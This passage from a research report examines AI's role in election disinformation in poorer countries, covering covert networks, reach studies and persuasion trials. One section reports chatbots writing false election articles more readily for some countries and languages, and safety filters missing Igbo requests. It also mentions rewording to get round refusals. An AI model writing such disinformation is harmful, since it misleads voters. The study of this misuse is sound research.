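A reasonable guess is that fact-checkers recognised half of the AI-made images and videos from those years. Many of the fakes were crude, and fact-checkers can also trace a picture's source or ask the person in it. A lower guess of one in five is close to the 24 per cent of videos that Miyachi and Uys's detector caught at its strict setting, but that detector analysed only the file.

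BOOM's records also make the higher figure unlikely. In 111 of its 258 checks, the item was old or unrelated footage, which can't be a newly generated fake. If checkers had recognised only one in five AI items, more than a third of the 135 other items not identified as AI would have to be AI that nobody noticed. A plausible share is therefore about 1 to 3 per cent for the WhatsApp messages and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent for BOOM's checks. Even with these large corrections, AI would still account for a small minority.

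The counts are less certain for audio, because the best record of Nigeria's 2023 election largely leaves out voice recordings. If many of those recordings were AI clones, AI's share of the disinformation could have been several times higher than the published counts suggest.

The low shares provide almost no evidence about how much of the text was written by AI. A chatbot could have written the caption on an old photograph or the wording of a forged letter, and a fact-checker would still have recorded an old photograph and a forged letter. If AI-written text counts as AI content, the true share in 2024 could have been far above 5 per cent without anyone noticing.

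Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole rise since 2024. For it alone to explain the increase in Bangladesh from about 2 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2026, fact-checkers would have had to become six times as likely to recognise AI, or four times as likely if we count only videos.

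## Does AI help organised campaigns produce more?

AI has helped at least one campaign produce more. A Russian-linked news site more than doubled its output after September 2023, when it began using a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Covert networks in Rwanda, Ghana and the Philippines have also used chatbots to write political posts in bulk, but nobody has measured whether they posted more than they would have without it. Few people outside these networks seem to have responded to the posts.

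Researchers can sometimes establish that a campaign used AI without AI-detection software. Some operators accidentally post the instructions they gave a chatbot, and the company that runs the chatbot can match its records with posts online.

### A news site that changed its methods in a day

DC Weekly was a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet, with a professional design and invented journalists. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the operation in December 2023. It used the site to publish false stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, so that others could cite them as American journalism. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

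*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses an almost complete record of the site before its exposure to analyse the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site's operators copied articles nearly word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched other outlets' articles. One article published that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

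After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. This comparison excludes the two months just before the switch, when output dropped sharply, because including them would have made the increase look larger. The drop may mean that the operators were reorganising, and they could have added staff or money at the same time as AI. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other internal changes.

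Copying articles is less work than rewriting them, so the most likely reason AI would raise the output of a site that had copied its articles is that the operators had been short of suitable ones to copy. With a language model, they could have a Fox News report, or one in Russian, rewritten in English with the slant they wanted. Leaked notes show that they asked for articles critical of US support for Ukraine and favourable to Donald Trump. They also had the model score articles for importance, which probably saved time in choosing them.

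Most of these articles were ordinary news. The site needed a steady supply of it to look real, so that readers would trust the dozen or more stories that the operation had invented. Wack and colleagues counted all articles and don't report whether the site published more invented stories after the switch, although they describe the increase as one in disinformation. Some of the rewritten news was presumably misleading too, given its slant.

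The study's evidence on the range of topics is less clear than its evidence on output. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each article among 28 topics and calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that the model assigns to topic i. An article about only one topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads more evenly over several. The average score rose 55 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.45, which the study calls "almost twice". This shows that articles mixed more topics on average, but it does not show that the site as a whole covered more. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of broader coverage.

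Rewriting did not make the articles noticeably less effective. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets increased agreement with their main claims, and the older articles' slightly larger effect was not statistically significantly different. Readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed between the two sets by about 1 per cent of the scale. Judging from the reported p-value, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 5 per cent.

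This is good evidence about DC Weekly but weak evidence about domestic campaigns in poorer countries. A website can publish as many articles as its owners like, whereas a Kenyan hashtag campaign also needs accounts and followers. DC Weekly also published in English, so it had plenty of news to rewrite and a model that wrote the language well. In 2023, a campaign in Hausa or Dholuo would have had less news to rewrite and a model that wrote the language less well. But a campaign that pays people to write every post could save more labour by using AI than DC Weekly did, because DC Weekly used to copy and paste its articles.

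### Rwanda's 650,000 posts

Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, won over 98 per cent of the vote in 2017 and was expected to win again in July 2024. A month before the 2024 vote, *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a network of pro-Kagame accounts on X. The network included at least 464 accounts, which had produced more than 650,000 messages since January, according to an article by Wack carried by allAfrica (2024).

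The accounts drew the researchers' attention by flooding discussion of "Rwanda Classified", a set of investigative reports that covered the suspicious death of a journalist who had criticised the government. Earlier networks in Africa often gave themselves away by posting identical text from many accounts. This network rarely repeated text, because its operators had ChatGPT vary the wording. But they sometimes mistakenly posted their prompts along with ChatGPT's answers, which helped the researchers find related accounts.

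It is unclear how many of the 650,000 messages AI wrote. VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024) implies that AI wrote or illustrated all of them, but Wack wrote only that ChatGPT was one of the network's tools. OpenAI investigated after the Clemson report and banned the ChatGPT accounts involved. Its *Rwandan election content* (2024) attributes "at least in the thousands of tweets" to the network, a minimum far below 650,000. People, other software or ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI didn't find could have produced the rest.

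VOA reports that 52 per cent of the messages concerned the conflict in neighbouring Congo rather than the election, and 16 per cent attacked Kagame's critics, which leaves about a third praising his achievements. One hashtag about Congo appeared in over 145,000 posts.

The total works out at only about eight posts per account a day. Kenya's paid influencers could post far faster than that before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI saw some Rwandan accounts post hundreds of times an hour, which suggests automated posting, but software for that is much older than chatbots.

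None of the posts OpenAI found received more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and many received none. However, the network's hashtags were at times among the ten most popular on X in Rwanda, so people who followed none of its accounts could see them. Many other accounts used the same hashtags, so the hashtags might have trended without the network. Likes may also be the wrong test of success, because Wack expected that someone would use the posts as evidence of Kagame's popularity, which was possible even if nobody liked them.

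At least one account stayed active after the election. Forbidden Stories, the journalists' network behind "Rwanda Classified", found it posting images of the South African and Congolese presidents perched above piles of minerals. The images were made with Grok, X's AI model, and other accounts posted one of them at least five times in four days.

### Two networks in Ghana

In Ghana's presidential election of 7 December 2024, two covert networks supported Mahamudu Bawumia, the vice-president and the governing party's candidate, against the former president John Mahama.

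NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found one such campaign, aimed at Ghana's election. *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* (Dimitriadis, 2024) reports that 171 fake accounts on X were using ChatGPT to praise the governing party and demean its rival. One of their hashtags called Mahama, the rival party's candidate, a drunk. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the accounts as only "likely" using ChatGPT, so AI use is less certain here than in cases that rest on OpenAI's own records.

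OpenAI found the other network and described it in *Covert influence operation* (2025). The operators presented a website called Empowering Ghana as representing a youth initiative, but OpenAI linked it to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. They used ChatGPT to write the site's articles, many of its social media posts and the replies to those posts. They would ask for 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, then post all 30 from a single account.

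The network's operators used AI to write comments, but they still lacked an audience. Many of their Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, of which the chatbot wrote 30, so real readers probably left at most two. The Instagram account had around 900,000 followers, but 54 per cent of them also followed the same account about Australian legislation, which suggests that many were fake. Empowering Ghana had 1,535 followers on X, where the following was less obviously inflated.

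OpenAI banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts before the election, but the website and its social media accounts kept publishing until the day after the vote. The operators may have stored up material, switched to another chatbot or written the last posts themselves.

### From India to the Philippines

Commercial firms also ran the networks that OpenAI found in India and the Philippines. STOIC, an Israeli company that manages political campaigns, ran the Indian one. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), it had been posting about the war in Gaza and related subjects in other countries. In May 2024, during India's general election, it began posting English comments that criticised the governing BJP and praised Congress. OpenAI disrupted the Indian activity within 24 hours. STOIC also seems to have been preparing a campaign in Ghana. Some accounts switched from one country's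 politics to another's, which is easier when a chatbot writes the posts.

The Philippine network promoted President Ferdinand Marcos in early 2025, before the midterm elections in May. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) links it to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. The company's staff gave ChatGPT social media posts about current events, asked it to suggest themes for replies, and then had it write comments of up to ten words in English and Taglish, a mix of English and Tagalog. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos from the network's own five channels. On Facebook, the staff aimed to swamp the comments under news reports. OpenAI found thousands of comments, none of which drew more than single-digit engagement. The company also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the operation, so a client may have paid for a campaign that had very little influence.

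OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that got further. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles that praised Russia and criticised Western countries. African news websites published articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages connected with the campaign, according to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. The articles reached real news sites because editors accepted a fictitious author, and a human ghostwriter could have exploited the same weakness.

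The table gives OpenAI's findings. The last column uses the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads from 1 (lowest) to 6.

| Target | Operator | AI-written material | Response | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 2024 | People in Rwanda | At least thousands of posts | Single-digit engagement at most; hashtags sometimes trended | Not given |
| Ghana, 2024 | DigitSol | Articles, posts and batches of 30 comments | Probably 0 to 2 real comments on most Instagram posts | 2 |
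| India, 2024 | STOIC | English comments, number not given | Little or none beyond its own accounts | 2 |
| Philippines, 2025 | Comm&Sense | At least thousands of comments | Single-digit engagement at most | 2 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 2026 report | Probably Russian | Commentary articles and Facebook posts | Little on social media; articles on news websites | Low 4 |

The same report describes how a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network, generated seven posts with a single prompt. Six X accounts posted one each. The most popular post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that AI content did not seem to be "the decisive factor" in engagement.

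The Rybar user also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The proposal included local agents and large public events as well as online activity. The user's most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, and writing posts would presumably be a small part of that. OpenAI found no sign that any of the activity on the ground took place.

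These cases may not be typical. OpenAI sees only what people do with its models, so it has no record of campaigns that run downloadable models on their own computers. Competent operators are also harder to catch than those who post their prompts or use one account for 30 comments. The low engagement in the table could therefore partly reflect which networks OpenAI found. The company has a commercial interest in showing that it stops misuse early.

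Meta can observe accounts on its platforms whatever software their operators use. In 2024 its threat disruption policy director said that networks were not using generative AI in "terribly sophisticated ways", according to Dawn. Two years later, Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) included a special section on domestic activity in Pakistan that made wide use of AI, and its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) included one on AI-enabled operations in general. AI use has probably spread among the networks that Meta catches, though Meta may also be paying it more attention. Some operations still use human labour. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions a Russian operation that used freelance social media managers in Africa who did not know whom they were working for.

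### What Indian campaign workers did with AI

Company reports show what operators posted but seldom why. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a different study from the similarly titled one on DC Weekly, is more useful for understanding their reasons. It draws on interviews with 37 people in India in June 2024, including political consultants, influencers, advertisers and fact-checkers. It also includes interviews with 35 people in Taiwan, none of whom made content for a living.

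The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and found they could do so without hiding their use of AI. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph. He said people who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real".

Creators also had practical reasons to avoid hidden fakes. Some feared arrest or a defamation case, and several founders of AI companies had refused requests they considered unethical. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who ran one of these companies, began putting a visible watermark on his work after a deepfake of a film actress caused a national scandal. Balram Vishwakarma, who ran a marketing firm and a popular Instagram page, said his industry was so small that he would lose work if people caught him doing something shady.

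Fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer voice clones made with the software ElevenLabs after it introduced a fee of one dollar a month. The researchers think users were worried about linking their clones to an identifiable payment account, since the price was negligible. That is plausible, although even a tiny fee can put off people who are only playing with a tool.

None of this would deter someone using an anonymous account they can easily abandon. The interviews also can't show how common hidden fakes were. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and some agreed to have their names published. People who make illegal deepfakes for a living would be unlikely to agree to an interview with Microsoft researchers.

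One influencer said in an interview that ChatGPT wrote more varied captions than a hired writer would. The variety mattered because fact-checkers and journalists noticed when many accounts posted the same words, and would point out that someone had paid for them. Campaigns still paid people to post, because labour in India was cheap. In this case, AI mainly made the posts harder to recognise as a campaign rather than increasing their number.

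AI saved more work in translation and video. Shrivastav, who comes from north India, could take on campaigns anywhere in the country because local staff used ChatGPT to translate their language into rough English for him. Another consultant could type a prompt to make a video of a message that would once have been a still image. Creators could also adapt a video to the caste and occupation of its intended viewers.

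Daepp and colleagues argue that production costs and limited distribution don't explain why political deepfakes were rare in 2024. They point out that campaigns can buy distribution from influencers and content farms. But campaigns have to pay for that distribution whether or not they use AI, so being able to buy it is weak evidence that distribution doesn't limit what they achieve.

### Do language models refuse less often for poorer countries?

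A chatbot can save a campaign labour only if it writes what it is asked to write. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* with 440 false claims that fact-checkers in Nigeria, Pakistan, Nepal and five other places had debunked. They turned each claim into a request for an article, then swapped in people, cities and other details from 195 countries.

Llama 3.3, a downloadable model from Meta, wrote the English article in 65.6 per cent of cases when the request was about the United States and 83.3 per cent when it was about Eswatini. Across all countries, the rate tended to be higher where the United Nations' Human Development Index was lower. The correlation was −0.355, so the index accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation between countries.

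The results also varied by language. In a smaller test with answers checked by native speakers, Llama wrote more than 97 per cent of the articles requested in Nepali. OpenAI's GPT-4o often wrote all of them in Urdu but was more cautious in Igbo. Meta's separate filter for blocking harmful requests flagged 43 per cent of those in English but only 9 per cent of those in Igbo.

The test's design may partly explain the gap between countries. One request was for an article reporting two cases of Marburg virus, which would be more plausible in some African countries than in the United States. A model might also write a false article about Eswatini because it has too little information about the country to identify the claim as false.

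The gap is also too small to matter much to a determined propagandist. If each attempt succeeded independently, an article about the United States would take 1.5 attempts on average and one about Eswatini 1.2. In practice a model may keep refusing the same request, but the user can reword it or try another model. Khan and colleagues measured what models would write, not how people used them, and their two main models date from 2024. The networks in Rwanda, Ghana and the Philippines mostly asked for praise of one politician and criticism of another, which a chatbot has much less reason to refuse than a false claim about a disease.

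### Would the networks have posted less without AI?

AI probably helps organised campaigns produce more long articles. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people to produce almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its work on the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Many of those items were blogs, memes and fake personas, which take time to make. A language model could do much of that writing, and the operation behind DC Weekly used one.

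The case that AI helps campaigns produce more is much weaker for short posts, which made up most of the output in Rwanda and the Philippines. At the rough Kenyan price of 27 US cents for a human-written post, 5,000 comments would cost about $1,350, including posting. A marketing company with a political client could easily afford that. AI may have made these campaigns a little cheaper and their posts more varied without making the campaigns any larger.

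Researchers could test this by counting each network's posts before and after OpenAI cut off its access. If AI had raised output, posting should fall after the ban and recover when the operators find a replacement. Empowering Ghana, which kept publishing after its ban, would be a good place to start, but OpenAI would have to release the exact date of the ban.

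## Does AI-made disinformation reach more people?

Networks in Ghana and the Philippines used ChatGPT to write large batches of comments, and almost nobody responded. This fits the view of many researchers that the hard part of spreading disinformation is getting people to see it, and that AI does little to help with that. On X, however, false posts made with AI have reached slightly larger audiences than similar false posts made without it.

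Reach is the least well measured of the three outcomes, particularly in poorer countries. Fact-checkers can count AI-made items and researchers can run persuasion experiments almost anywhere, but only the platforms have data on who saw the items.

### The distribution bottleneck

In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that getting false content into people's feeds costs far more than making it. One of their examples is an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly affected the stock market. The picture was poor, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue tick and looked like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. An old photograph of a bombing might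 have worked as well.

If they are right, free content makes little difference to what a campaign can achieve. Suppose a tenth of a campaign's budget pays for making posts and the rest for spreading them. If AI makes production free, the same budget buys only about 11 per cent more distribution.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a larger supply of falsehoods increases consumption only if people want more of them than they can already find. They see no sign of unmet demand, because false content is already free, plentiful and mostly ignored. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most of it. Attention is also limited, so an AI post that people do see probably replaces something else they would have seen.

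Most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, as they acknowledge. A false post may face less competition in a district with few news sources in its own language. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more impact where few messages circulate, but see no clear reason why it would do better there than other content. One possible reason is that few people bother to make content by hand for a small language group, while AI can translate it for almost nothing.

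### Five million WhatsApp groups

The BJP has spent about a decade building a network to distribute its messages. Rest of World investigated it in *Inside the BJP's WhatsApp Machine* (2024) with Digital Witness Lab, a research group at Princeton University. The article's figure of at least 5 million WhatsApp groups comes from the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, not from the investigation. Party leaders told the newspaper they could get a message from Delhi to anywhere in India within 12 minutes.

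Outsiders can't check the total because WhatsApp doesn't publish a list of groups. TIME reported that in 2019 the party planned three groups for each of 927,533 polling booths, or about 2.8 million groups. A party official told Rest of World that there were around 8,000 groups in Himachal Pradesh, a state of roughly 7 million people. At that rate, the whole country would have about 1.6 million. The 5 million figure may therefore be too high, but even 1.6 million groups would be an enormous network.

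The investigation focused on Mandi, a Himalayan town of about 26,000 people where BJP-affiliated administrators ran more than 400 groups. In January 2024 an electrician there saw a Facebook video of police dragging young men away. The footage showed a 2022 protest in Hyderabad, but the captions claimed that the men had attacked a Hindu procession in Mumbai. He posted it in a group for finding odd jobs, and within 10 minutes it had reached groups with more than 1,700 local members. A video made with AI would probably not have spread any faster.

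Running these groups takes a lot of work. A BJP worker said he had 500 volunteers for social media in Mandi. Another party organiser spent three to four hours a day adding phone numbers to groups by hand, using three WhatsApp accounts to avoid spam detection. The party began building the state's network in 2014 and had finished the basic structure by 2017, long before ChatGPT. Shivam Shankar Singh, a consultant who used to work with the BJP, said that "distribution matters more than narrative." A rival party could use a chatbot to produce as many messages as the BJP, but it would still lack the phone numbers and volunteers.

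The BJP may have more to gain from AI than its rivals. Once a network exists, sending another message costs almost nothing, so making the content accounts for more of the remaining cost. The attention of the network's members would still limit how much of that content they saw.

Digital Witness Lab studied 8,169 messages from 20 of Mandi's groups around the opening of the Ram temple in Ayodhya in January 2024. In the 15 groups that party workers ran, openly or otherwise, messages rose from about 253 to 489 a day. In the five community groups, they rose only from 62 to 72. This is good evidence that the party could quickly send more messages. The researchers didn't record which messages were AI-made, so the study can't show whether AI content travelled further.

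Fewer than 150 of the messages had passed through five or more forwards, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024). A sample of messages labelled "forwarded many times", like Garimella and Chauchard's, would therefore miss more than 98 per cent of what these groups received, including anything that party workers posted directly or copied and pasted between groups. Group sizes don't measure reach either, because the researchers couldn't tell how many members opened the messages.

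### An advert test in India

A campaign without a network can reach people by buying adverts. In May 2024, during India's general election, the campaign group Ekō and India Civil Watch International tested whether Meta would sell them advertising. Ekō's *As India election underway* (2024) describes 22 adverts in five languages, each with an image from a widely used AI tool. Some of the texts called for burning Muslims, one called for the execution of a prominent politician, and others claimed that people were destroying voting machines.

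Meta approved 14 of the 22 adverts within 24 hours. It rejected five for hate speech or incitement, and three because they might be political adverts, which only authorised accounts can run. The researchers had used dummy accounts set up outside India and scheduled the adverts for the "silence period" that begins 48 hours before voting, when India prohibits election advertising.

The researchers withdrew all the adverts before publication, so nobody saw them. Meta told Storyboard18 that it could not comment on these adverts because the researchers had deleted them immediately, and that it also checks adverts after they go live. If the researchers had let the 14 run, Meta might have removed some of them soon afterwards.

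The test shows serious failures in Meta's review, but it doesn't show that AI helped the adverts get approved. The researchers submitted no adverts with ordinary photographs for comparison, and the words alone should have been enough for Meta to reject many of the adverts. AI may have made it easier to try again. After some rejections, the researchers changed a few words or generated another image within minutes, and the new versions passed in less than 12 hours. But they could also have swapped one stock photograph for another. Submitting the same texts with both kinds of picture would test whether AI images make approval more likely.

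An approved advert's reach depends heavily on how much the advertiser spends. AI would increase reach per rupee only if Meta charged less to show AI-made adverts, for example because more people clicked on them.

### What recommendation feeds change

TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts show people videos from accounts they don't follow. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in their 2023 essay that on such platforms "it only matters what the content is, not who created it", and that some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views. This is a large exception to their argument, and short video has become more important since then. Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) says that almost free production and expanding distribution platforms are together reshaping what people see online.

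Cheap production also lets a campaign make many attempts. If each video has a probability p of becoming a hit, the chance that at least one of n videos does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each video has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a hit, ten videos have a 1 per cent chance of producing at least one. The 576 AI videos that Dismislab found on Bangladeshi Facebook pages would have a 44 per cent chance. This calculation assumes that each video's chance is independent of the others, which is unlikely if a feed stops recommending near-copies. Posting more videos also helps a campaign less when every other campaign does the same. If they all post 50 times as many, viewers won't have 50 times as many hours to watch, so each video's chance of becoming a hit falls.

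Fact-checkers and media-literacy groups in Taiwan told Daepp and colleagues that content farms, which build audiences so they can sell advertising or the accounts themselves, were expanding from text into video. Video could help the farms reach people through recommendation feeds. It may also help them avoid correction, because few of the fact-checkers and other specialists interviewed in Taiwan and India were active on short-video platforms, and most fact-checking organisations still published their findings as text.

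AI translation can help campaigns address people who speak other languages. Ethan Tu, who founded Taiwan AI Labs, described suspicious accounts that argued with each other on a Taiwanese forum and, at the same time, in English in the United States. His account is evidence that operators can write for a new audience, but it doesn't show that the audience noticed them. In India, a campaign that translates a false video into Kannada or Assamese still needs a feed, a network or an advertising budget to reach people who speak those languages.

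### Comparing AI posts with other posts

Three studies compare AI and non-AI posts on X, and their results seem to conflict.

| Study | AI posts compared with | What the researchers held constant | Result for AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Other posts that users flagged as misleading | Topic, media type, account size, month and other factors | 12% more views |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Other misleading images or videos that users flagged | Month and media type | More common than expected among the top 1% |
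| Livernoche and colleagues | All other images in election posts | The account's political leaning | Fewer views |

In the first study, by Drolsbach and colleagues, AI posts also received 16 per cent more reposts and 19 per cent more likes after adjustment. They came from accounts with fewer followers, about 596,000 on average compared with 882,000 for other misleading posts. This fits the idea that a feed can boost posts from smaller accounts, although these accounts were still large on average.

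In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used newer data from the same crowdsourced notes, running to January 2026. They paired about 152,000 notes with the images or videos they concerned, and classed a post as viral if its combined reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1 per cent for its month and media type. AI's share of the viral posts averaged 1.56 times its share of all posts in the sample for images, and 1.25 times for videos. For real images with false captions, the most common kind of cheapfake, the ratio was 0.91.

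An AI image therefore had roughly a 1.6 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent. The study may overstate the difference in reach because it measures total reactions instead of views. AI posts tended to attract likes rather than replies or reposts, so the same number of viewers could produce a higher score. Chrysidis and colleagues also didn't adjust for topic or account size.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in Canada. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, they ran an AI-image detector on election-related images from the week of the vote. AI images made up 7.9 per cent of the image posts on X but received only 0.5 per cent of the views. The average AI post therefore had about a seventeenth as many views as the average post with another image. Most accounts that frequently posted AI images had small followings, and the researchers didn't adjust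 for this. Realistic fabricated scenes were rare but got more views than most other kinds of political AI image.

The results differ largely because the studies made different comparisons. The Canadian study compared AI images, even ones that almost nobody saw, with all other election images, including genuine ones. The two studies of flagged posts compared AI falsehoods with other falsehoods, but only in posts that had attracted enough attention for somebody to write a note. If unsuccessful AI fakes escape notice more often than unsuccessful cheapfakes, these studies will exaggerate AI's advantage.

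Evidence from other platforms is also mixed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined TikTok search results in Spain, Germany and Poland and found that users shared posts with AI imagery about 1.15 times as often as other posts. The search terms included the Pope as well as politicians. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) examined 239,526 Instagram images from the US presidential election. Memes increased engagement, including those made with AI, but AI alone did not. Format may therefore matter more than the use of AI.

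Even if AI caused the whole 12 per cent difference that Drolsbach and colleagues found, its effect on total reach would be small. AI posts were 7.3 per cent of their sample, so AI would have raised the sample's total views by less than 1 per cent compared with the same posts made without it. At an AI share of about a quarter, as in Lupa's 2025 checks, the increase would be about 3 per cent. The total could rise further if AI also led people to make extra posts, as long as those posts did not just take views from other falsehoods.

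These studies give no separate results for India, Bangladesh or African countries. Drolsbach and colleagues could probably produce a rough estimate for Brazil from their existing data. About 6 per cent of the posts in their sample, or roughly 5,000, were in Portuguese. If AI posts were as common among these as in the full sample, there would be around 370 of them.

### Why famous clips are poor evidence

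An AI-generated video of a fruit seller in Bangladesh drew more than 8 million views, but its reach may not be typical, because researchers and journalists noticed it partly for its popularity. If one clip in 100 gets 8 million views and the other 99 get 10,000 each, the average is about 90,000, nine times what a typical clip receives. In Assam, one Instagram account drew most of the views of the AI posts that campaigners found, so the average is a poor measure of how many people saw the other posts.

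Besides repeat views, the counts may include views from outside the country and views that someone paid for. Even people who buy fake engagement can find it hard to spot. One person Daepp and colleagues interviewed had hired an operation to post supportive comments, then found that the same accounts had previously posted for the party she opposed.

Researchers could use Dismislab's 21 Bangladeshi pages for a fairer comparison. They would need to collect every video the pages posted during a fixed period, including those few people watched, and pair AI videos with non-AI videos on the same subject from the same page and week. They would then compare how many different people in Bangladesh each video reached within, say, seven days, excluding paid promotion. The median difference within pairs would be more useful than the average, which one very popular video could distort. Meta would have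 to supply the reach figures, because public view counts include repeat views.

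## Does AI change what voters believe?

Chatbots can change people's political opinions in conversations that hold their attention. There is much less evidence that deepfakes persuade people better than older kinds of fakes. AI can also affect beliefs when nobody has used it, because a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as an AI fake. Most experiments on these effects took place in wealthy countries, and none shows that AI changed the result of an election.

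### Deepfakes and the same lie in other forms

How much AI increases the harm from a false story depends on what the campaign would have used instead. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested invented scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged politicians' reputations, though fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage. Text-only fakes did not do substantial damage. A campaign could therefore do more harm by using AI to make a video instead of forging a letter. It would probably gain less from AI if it would otherwise have edited a real clip, because that also produces a fake video.

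PoliSciData summarises two randomised experiments with professionally made deepfakes. Many viewers found them believable, but they were not uniquely persuasive compared with other forms of misinformation. This may differ from Dan's result because people can believe a claim without reacting to it strongly. Someone might accept a written report of a bribe as readily as a video of it, but think worse of the politician after watching him take the money. For news articles, AI seems to make little difference, since DC Weekly's AI-rewritten articles were about as convincing as its copied ones.

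The largest trial of a deepfake outside wealthy countries seems to have taken place in Kenya. In *Making Sense of AI-Generated Disinformation*, Wack and Prochaska (2026) showed 7,000 survey respondents an AI-generated clip of presidential candidates discussing their part in an invented corruption scheme, along with comments that varied in how sceptical they were. Support for the targeted politician fell when the comments did not mention that the clip was synthetic, and sceptical comments partly restored it. Respondents also dismissed the deepfake more readily if it targeted a candidate they supported.

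Wack and Prochaska tested the effect of the comments rather than the technology, so their results don't show whether a forged letter making the same accusation would have done less damage. But the comments matter in Kenya because campaigns can already buy them. Paid influencers could fill the replies to a deepfake with outrage, or call a genuine video fake.

In *Synthetic Diversity*, Wack and Parry (2025) tested a tactic similar to the use of synthetic voters in Bangladesh. Groups that want the Western Cape to secede from South Africa, a cause associated with the white minority, had used AI to create non-white supporters. The researchers recreated one of the adverts with avatars of different ethnicities reading the same text. They analysed answers from 875 people in the province, including 130 who saw no video.

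A Black avatar did not produce significantly more support for independence than a white one, and matching the avatar to the viewer's ethnicity made no significant difference across the whole sample. Black participants who saw a Black avatar thought that about 7 more in every 100 of the province's residents supported independence, but they did not feel significantly warmer towards the movement themselves. This is weak evidence of an effect, because it was the only significant result among the article's ten tests of avatars and AI labels. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. The experiment also did not compare the avatar with a Black actor, whom the movement could have hired instead.

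Even a persuasive fake has to reach many people to change an election result. Ruto won Kenya's 2022 election by about 1.6 percentage points, so about 0.8 per cent of voters would have had to switch from Ruto to Odinga to erase his lead. If a fake made 2 per cent of its viewers switch, which would be a large effect for one video, about 40 per cent of all voters would have had to see it.

### Chatbots that argue

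The best-known trials of political chatbots appeared in Nature and Science in December 2025. For the Nature study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants gave their views before and after the chat, and the researchers compared those who had talked to the Harris model with those who had talked to the Trump model. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the Trump model moved potential Harris voters by 2.3.

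Similar trials around the 2025 elections in Canada, with more than 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100, produced larger effects of around 10 points among voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. Effects also reached double figures in Massachusetts, where people discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans already had a firm opinion of Trump, and probably far fewer had thought much about psychedelics.

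The Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in the UK, including ordinary people recruited online and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Both studies measured agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale.

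| Attempt to persuade | Comparison group | Average effect | Study |
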